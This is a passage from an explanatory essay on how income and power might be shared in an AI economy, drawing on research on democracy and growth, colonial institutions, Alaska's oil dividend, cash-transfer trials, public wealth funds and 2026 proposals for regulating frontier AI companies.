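Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson estimate in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019) that a country that becomes democratic has a GDP per person about 20 per cent higher after 25 years than it would have had otherwise. They used data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. The gain amounts to an extra 0.7 percentage points of growth a year, which is valuable but much too small to turn a poor country into a rich one. The result is evidence against the argument, often made by supporters of strong rulers, that democracy slows growth.

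Countries tend to become democratic after an economic slump, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mistake some of the recovery for an effect of democracy. The four economists therefore compared democratising countries with others whose GDP had recently followed a similar path. They also used the fact that democracy spreads in regional waves, as it did in Eastern Europe after 1989. Growth after such a wave shows the effect of democracy if neighbours' revolutions make a country more likely to democratise but don't otherwise affect its economy. The second condition is doubtful because neighbours trade with one another and share economic crises, though the economists tried to allow for this. Their different methods gave similar results.

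The gains from growth could still go mainly to the rich. In a 2015 study, the same four economists found that democracy raises tax revenue as a share of GDP but has no robust effect on inequality. Voters can use elections to demand a larger share, but they may not get it.

### Colonial institutions and disputed death rates

The best-known claim that institutions last for centuries comes from *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), by Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson. They argued that Europeans settled where large numbers of them could survive, as in New Zealand, and demanded secure property and limits on government. Where malaria and yellow fever killed Europeans, colonial powers set up small regimes to extract wealth. Both kinds of institution outlasted colonial rule.

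In "The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" (2001), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson used the death rates of early settlers, soldiers and clergy to separate the effect of institutions on national income from other causes. They reasoned that those deaths happened too long ago to affect today's incomes directly, so any connection must run through institutions. In 64 former colonies, higher death rates went with weaker protection against seizure of property in the late twentieth century, and weaker protection went with much lower incomes. The estimates imply that the difference in protection between Nigeria and Chile would make Chile about seven times as rich as Nigeria.

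In a 2012 comment, the economist David Albouy found that 36 of the 64 countries had been assigned death rates from other countries, often on the basis of mistaken or conflicting evidence. The data also mixed rates for soldiers in barracks with rates for labourers, bishops, and soldiers on campaign, who died much more often. When Albouy corrected for these problems, the link between death rates and property protection became weak, and the range of plausible effects on income was often infinite, so the data could no longer show how much institutions mattered.

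Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied that Albouy had discarded more than half of their sample and that their result survived if they capped the most extreme death rates. Others had already pointed out that settlers brought their education as well as their laws, so death rates could affect incomes through schooling. Institutions may still matter as much as the original study claimed, and the Korean comparison suggests they can matter enormously. But the sevenfold difference is too fragile to use as an estimate of how much a constitution written today will affect people in 200 years.

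### Alaska's dividend

In 1976, as oil money was about to arrive, Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the royalties into a Permanent Fund that politicians can invest but not spend. Governor Jay Hammond wanted every resident to receive a dividend from its earnings, partly so that voters would have a reason to defend the fund. The first dividend, paid in 1982, was $1,000 a person.

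*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, 2022) tests the common expectation that cash payments make recipients stop working, using the annual payments Alaska has made to its residents since 1982. Because no other state is quite like Alaska, the study compares it with a weighted mix of states whose employment had followed a similar path before 1982. Over the following three decades, the share of Alaskans with a job was no different from the share in the comparison. The share working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher, an increase of about 17 per cent.

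Some Alaskans may have worked less because of the dividend, while others may have found jobs because people spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants. The payment has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, so the result can't show what people would do if it were enough to live on.

Alberta, Canada's oil province, is a rough comparison. Like Alaska, it created a savings fund in 1976, but it didn't pay regular dividends, and it stopped making regular deposits in 1987. In 2025 Alberta's fund held about C$30 billion, while Alaska, with about a sixth as many people, had more than US$80 billion in its fund. The dividend may have helped protect Alaska's fund by giving residents a stake in it. But Alaska's constitution also required the deposits, and we can't tell from these two cases which safeguard did more.

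The dividend has proved less secure than the fund. In 1999, 83 per cent of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. Oil prices later collapsed, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that year's payment. The state supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature has to approve the dividend each year like any other spending. Since 2018, the fund's earnings have also paid for much of the state government, so a larger dividend leaves less for schools and roads. Governor Mike Dunleavy won election that year after promising full payments, but legislators have repeatedly approved less. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as in 1982, though that amount now buys less than a third of what it did then. The old formula would have given well over $3,000.

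The dividend has outlived Hammond, who died in 2005, by two decades. He was half right that recipients would protect it. No politician has dared to abolish it, but voters haven't stopped the legislature from cutting it. The constitution protects the money in the fund but does not mention the dividend.

### What carries over to AI

Both explanations for Britain's eventual wage growth depend on employers needing people. In Allen's, extra capital eventually raised wages because machines needed operators. In Acemoglu and Johnson's, new industries had tasks that only people could do, and workers could strike for a share of the proceeds. Neither process would raise wages if AI and robots could also do the new tasks. Until then, both still could, particularly in physical jobs. The weavers' experience applies more readily to AI, because it shows that a group of workers can lose half their income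 while their industry booms, and that recovery can take longer than a working life.

The link between democracy and growth may also weaken. The 2019 study suggests that democracies grow faster partly because they invest more in schooling and health, which make workers more productive. That advantage would shrink in an economy that ran on AI. The colonial argument also depends on people being needed. Settlers could demand rights because colonies needed to attract them and unhappy settlers could go elsewhere.

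The evidence on oil is the most applicable to AI, because it concerns governments that could already fund themselves without taxing most of their people. The Gulf monarchies are the closest parallel, since foreigners do most of the private-sector work there and the authorities can deport those who strike. However, AI companies can move some of their work abroad, whereas oil lies under one country's soil, where its government can seize it. If the companies keep the money, as oil companies did before the 1970s, rulers would have less of it to spend on patronage and police, though the companies could still use it to influence the government.

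Alaskans and Norwegians got their share of the oil income as residents and voters, not by threatening to stop pumping the oil. People could claim a share of AI's income in the same way, even if nobody needed their labour. The experience of Alaska and Norway suggests that countries planning new public wealth funds should settle who is entitled to the income before it becomes large, and should protect the payments as well as the fund.

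Even these cases depend partly on people being needed. Most working-age Norwegians and Alaskans had jobs outside the oil industry, and Norway still collected taxes from them. No country has sustained a democracy when almost nobody's work was needed. Votes also matter only if the losers leave office. Botswana's president conceded defeat in 2024, but to stay in office he would have needed help from soldiers and officials, who could have refused.

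## Policies proposed to share AI's income, ownership and control

Several proposals would give people a share of AI's output, much as Alaska gives its residents a share of its oil money. Some would share income by taxing what AI earns and paying people cash. Others would share ownership by having people or their governments hold part of the capital. A third group concerns control, meaning who may direct the strongest AI systems and how fast companies may build them.

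Sharing income does not by itself change who holds power. In the earlier example of a town with ninety workers and ten owners, an equal payment to everyone raised average wellbeing the most, but the ten owners would still own every machine and decide what it does. Owning shares does not guarantee control either. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta but holds most of the votes, so a public fund that bought a tenth of the company would collect dividends but could not outvote him.

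### Paying people an income

A negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman popularised in 1962, pays people who earn little and withdraws the payment as they earn more. Suppose the state pays $15,000 a year to someone with no earnings and reduces the payment by 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone who earns $10,000 receives another $10,000, and at $30,000 the payment stops. People pay 50 per cent tax on anything they earn above that.

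A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, whatever they earn. If it is also $15,000, and the state taxes all earnings at 50 per cent, everyone ends up with the same income as under the negative income tax, but more money passes through the government. If ninety people earn $60,000 and ten earn nothing, the negative income tax pays out $150,000, while the basic income pays out $1.5 million and the state takes most of it back in tax. The negative income tax's smaller payout is easier to defend in a budget, but officials have to know what each person currently earns, because someone who loses a job in March can't wait for next year's tax return.

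If nobody had a job, both schemes would pay out $1.5 million, and a tax on earnings would raise nothing. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that the taxes that fund governments today may stop working, starting with taxes on wages. Taxes on consumption would last longer, but they too would matter less once AI systems themselves used a growing share of resources. Governments would then depend mainly on taxing capital.

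A basic income also has to keep up with the economy. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that a fixed payment would soon become irrelevant, and considers linking it to output or to the total stock of capital. If an economy grew by 15 per cent a year, a fixed payment would fall from 20 per cent of GDP to 5 per cent in ten years. The starting cost is also high, since paying $12,000 a year to 270 million American adults would take $3.2 trillion, or about a tenth of GDP.

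### What people do with regular cash

The non-profit OpenResearch ran one of the largest American trials, partly with money from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. For three years, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month, while 2,000 others received $50. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that the first group was 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market and worked about 1.3 hours a week less. Not counting the payments, their incomes were about $1,500 a year lower, roughly an eighth of the extra money they received. They spent most of the freed time on leisure. A companion paper, *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), found that stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but the improvement was gone by the second.

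The charity GiveDirectly is running a longer trial in 295 Kenyan villages. In 44 of them, it pays every adult about $22.50 a month and has promised to do so for twelve years. In 80 villages the payments lasted only two years, in 71 each adult received about $500 at once, and 100 villages received nothing. After two years, according to *Universal Basic Income* by Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), people with the twelve-year promise worked as much in total as people without payments, but more of them worked for themselves, and their villages had more businesses with higher revenues. The two-year payments had noticeably smaller effects, although both groups had received the same amount by then. The promise of ten more years apparently made people more willing to save and invest.

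Tavneet Suri, one of the researchers, told Vox in 2023 that the long-term recipients were also the happiest, partly because they knew the money would keep coming. That fits the evidence that unemployed people feel better once they move onto a pension.

Neither trial tested an economy without jobs. The Americans lived among people who worked and knew their payments would end, so few had reason to give up a career. The Kenyans did well partly by starting businesses, which works only while their labour is worth something. Donors funded both trials, so nobody had to raise taxes or win an election to continue the payments. The trials are good evidence that modest payments don't make most people idle, but they are weak evidence about how people would live on such payments permanently.

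### Why Google DeepMind's economists prefer a negative income tax

Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluated eleven policies for managing the disruption AI may cause. They used four criteria: welfare and resilience, people's agency and democratic power, durability across different scenarios, and feasibility. A research paper with the same title covers 24 labour, welfare and tax measures under conditions ranging from mild disruption to a theoretical economy with no human labour. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy centred on a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

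In decision theory, regret is the gap between what a policy achieves and what the best policy for that situation would have achieved. Suppose, with invented scores out of ten, that unemployment insurance scores 9 if AI displaces few people and 2 if it takes most jobs. In the same two cases, basic income scores 4 and 9, and a negative income tax scores 8 and 7. The negative income tax is not the best policy in either case, but its largest regret is only 2, compared with 7 for unemployment insurance and 5 for basic income. A similar pattern is plausible in practice, because a negative income tax pays out little while most people have jobs and automatically pays more as earnings fall.

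The paper used an automated evaluation by multiple agents, which can compare many policies quickly and consistently but does not observe any of them working. If the agents run on similar language models, they may also overlook the same problems, so their agreement would add little. Jacobs and Imas both work for Google DeepMind, whose parent company would keep its assets and its authority over its AI under a negative income tax. That doesn't make the recommendation wrong, and agency was one of their criteria, but it is a reason to ask what the anchor leaves out.

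### How much control each kind of payment gives

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank proposals by how much control over capital they give citizens.

| Proposal | What citizens could do |
|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Hope that the owners of robots keep giving |
| Basic income | Vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies |
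| Public wealth fund | Also influence companies through the state's votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Vote their own shares and collect their own dividends |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Shut down machines they own |

A negative income tax would go beside basic income, near the top of this table, where citizens have the least control. The last row, kill switches, is meant as an extreme case. People with these switches could stop some of the machines, much as workers stop work in a strike, though Trammell and Ho accept that badly designed switches on critical infrastructure would be immensely dangerous.

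If control is worth having, people could in principle use their basic income to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give several reasons why the state might provide capital instead. People used to living on wages may save too little. Widespread ownership may also protect everyone, including those who own nothing, from a few very rich people with armies of drones. And a large fund can invest and vote more cheaply than millions of small shareholders.

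When people are free to sell their shares, ownership can become concentrated, as it did in Russia. In the early 1990s the government gave almost every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, and managers and investors accumulated them. To protect people's control over the economy, a basic capital scheme would probably have to restrict sales, which would limit what people could do with their own property.

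### A public fund in numbers

Suppose a country has 50 million people, and its government has a fund that holds a 10 per cent stake in AI companies together worth $5 trillion. The stake earns 6 per cent a year after inflation. The fund pays out 4 per cent as a dividend and reinvests the other 2, so the dividend keeps growing.

| Value of the companies | Public stake | Fund | Yearly payout | Dividend per person |
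|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion | 10% | $500 billion | $20 billion | $400 |
| $5 trillion | 40% | $2 trillion | $80 billion | $1,600 |
| $50 trillion | 10% | $5 trillion | $200 billion | $4,000 |

Nobody could live on $400 a year. To pay $12,000 a person, the fund would need $15 trillion, three times what all the companies in the first row are worth. A fund is more like insurance than a replacement for wages, because it pays a lot only if AI companies become enormously valuable, which is when people are most likely to need the money.

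How the government gets the stake matters as much as its size. If it borrows the $500 billion at 4 per cent interest and buys shares at the market price, the interest will use up the whole $20 billion payout. A fund shares much of AI's income only if it buys the shares for less than they are worth, if the shares later do better than investors expected, or if taxes on the well-off pay for the shares.

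*A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) suggests one way to pay less. Liam Byrne, a British MP, wants a National AI Dividend Fund that takes a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data helps to create private value. For instance, Byrne writes that firms such as Microsoft are being offered electricity grid connection dates as late as 2033. A government that could connect them sooner could ask for a share of the gains in return. Byrne also hopes a dividend would make AI more popular. In a King's College London poll he cites, 65 per cent of Britons expected the benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7 per cent expected society to share them fairly.

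Companies could also share their profits voluntarily. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, proposed that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. Such a promise costs little while nobody knows which company will earn such profits. In one illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on profits above that. If world output were $120 trillion, a company with a profit of $2.4 trillion would owe about $250 billion, or roughly $30 for each person on Earth.

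### Rules for the companies that build the strongest AI

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an outline for American legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that companies must slow down. Under the plan, as described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and the government could block its training or release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees. A much stronger model would have to go through a waiting period before it could help build the next one. Anthropic already makes each of its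 own new models wait 14 days. The law would also moderate the pace of the whole industry.

Amodei's plan would move a lot of power from companies to the federal government. He wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would share knowledge of the systems, even if they didn't share authority over them, making it harder for a chief executive to build a system secretly loyal to him or her. Waiting periods would give institutions more time to react. But the plan also relies on strict export controls to keep China behind, so it would help preserve the American lead.

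OpenAI made a different proposal on 30 November, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

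Until somebody fills those gaps, the proposal leaves power with the AI companies. A binding limit could spread some of that power by letting weaker competitors catch up with the leaders, though the leaders would still have far more computers to run their models on. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is also only a proxy for the model's abilities, because further training can make a model much better at finding software flaws without making it better at predicting text.

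Critics suspect the companies of writing rules to suit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture before.

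The suspicion is reasonable, because compliance costs burden small companies more. If testing costs $20 million per model, a company that spends $10 billion on training will hardly notice, but a start-up may give up. But Amodei's rules would cover only frontier models, which few start-ups can afford to train. The rules would also let the government stop Anthropic's own products.

The charge is stronger against rules that would protect companies from other regulators. In June, OpenAI published a separate plan that would have federal law override state laws on AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises that plan for describing the override in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors meant to replace state rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues, by contrast, that Congress should override state laws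 only with a federal law at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposes.

### Licensing without a licensing law

The American government already influences which models companies release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites companies to give federal agencies access to new frontier models up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare. The order explicitly forbids mandatory licensing, as the Federation of American Scientists notes.

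Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and released it widely only after officials agreed. The administration has not published the framework, so it is unclear even which models it covers (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*).

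This arrangement takes power from companies and gives it to the president, with very few checks. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, explains that officials could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the other. They could also hold back a company's model while approving a competitor's. These abuses are hypothetical, and the Center is a left-leaning critic of the administration, but the concern is bipartisan. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the order as an involuntary preapproval regime, and a scholar in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* warns that it could favour established companies and give future administrations too much leverage.

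Hardly any of these critics want the government to be powerless against a dangerous model. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict one temporarily if the government discloses the decision, courts can review it and Congress can overturn it. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects to an order that rests on executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. A law along Amodei's lines could fix this, though perhaps not soon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but one expert Stanton interviewed expects Trump to veto any regulation they pass.

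Rules for companies also don't cover how a government uses its own AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes requiring Congress to consent to major government AI systems, roughly as the Senate does to senior officials. This would substitute for some of the restraint that human soldiers and civil servants place on a president. Of the proposals here, this one most clearly divides power instead of moving it. It would do little if a party loyal to the president controlled Congress, and somebody would have to check that later updates had not changed the systems Congress approved.

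### Moving abroad, and countries with no AI companies

A country that taxes AI heavily may find that companies report their profits elsewhere. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent to discourage this, but in June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American groups from important parts of it. Owning shares in AI companies helps because, as Trammell and Ho point out, a shareholder still receives dividends after a company relocates, whereas the country it left may no longer be able to tax it. Data centres are also hard to move once built, although a company can credibly threaten to build the next one abroad.

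*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models, collected at the point of sale (tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write). A government could tax AI use in its country even if the AI company and its computers were abroad. If local businesses spent $2 billion a year on foreign AI, a 10 per cent surcharge would raise up to $200 million. The businesses would probably bear part of the cost through higher prices, and some would switch to open models on their own machines. Stronger countries may also retaliate. Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

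Countries without AI companies can also buy foreign shares, as Norway's fund does, but poor countries can't buy many. If a government invested $200 for each citizen and paid out 4 per cent, each would receive $8 a year. Waiting could make matters worse, because an early lead in AGI could become permanent if better AI, wider use and reinvestment kept reinforcing one another, as RAND models. American licensing also makes other countries dependent, because officials in Washington can now influence which foreigners get the best models and when. Reddy examines this dependence in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*.

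The more basic problem is that people in these countries, such as Kenyans, cannot vote in the United States. Alaskans could claim oil money from politicians who needed their support. Apart from their own taxes and investments, these countries would depend on treaties, aid or promises such as a windfall clause.

### Whether promises would bind anyone later

AI companies have made many proposals themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested capital accounts, wage insurance and a larger safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). If unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, Anthropic mentions basic income, public wealth funds and shared equity, though it says it is less certain about the right answers. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that such offers "cannot work", partly because social contracts "tend to get extracted from the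 powerful by the affected". That is too strong as a general rule, since Alaska's governor proposed the state's dividend before residents had demanded it, but it is a fair warning about offers that companies can withdraw.

OpenAI has already replaced one such policy, a cap on investors' returns. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised anything above that to its non-profit parent. When it restructured in 2025, it removed the cap and instead gave the non-profit about 26 per cent of the shares, with a right to more if their price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. The non-profit may do well out of the exchange, but OpenAI removed the cap before profits reached the enormous levels it was meant for.

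Governments also break their promises, though less often than pessimists fear. Trammell and Ho argue that transfers such as pensions could continue indefinitely, even after workers lose their bargaining power. In their view, rich people pay taxes partly because other rich people would punish anyone who didn't. But a shock or a new agreement among the rich could end this arrangement.

Transferring shares now is safer than promising payments later, because a future government would have to take away people's property to undo the transfer, whereas it could break the promise by spending less. The public also has more bargaining power now, while AI companies still need grid connections and employers still need staff. But a government can still take shares held in people's own names. In late 2010, Hungary told workers with private pension accounts to move the money to the state or lose their right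 to build up a state pension, and nearly all of them moved it.
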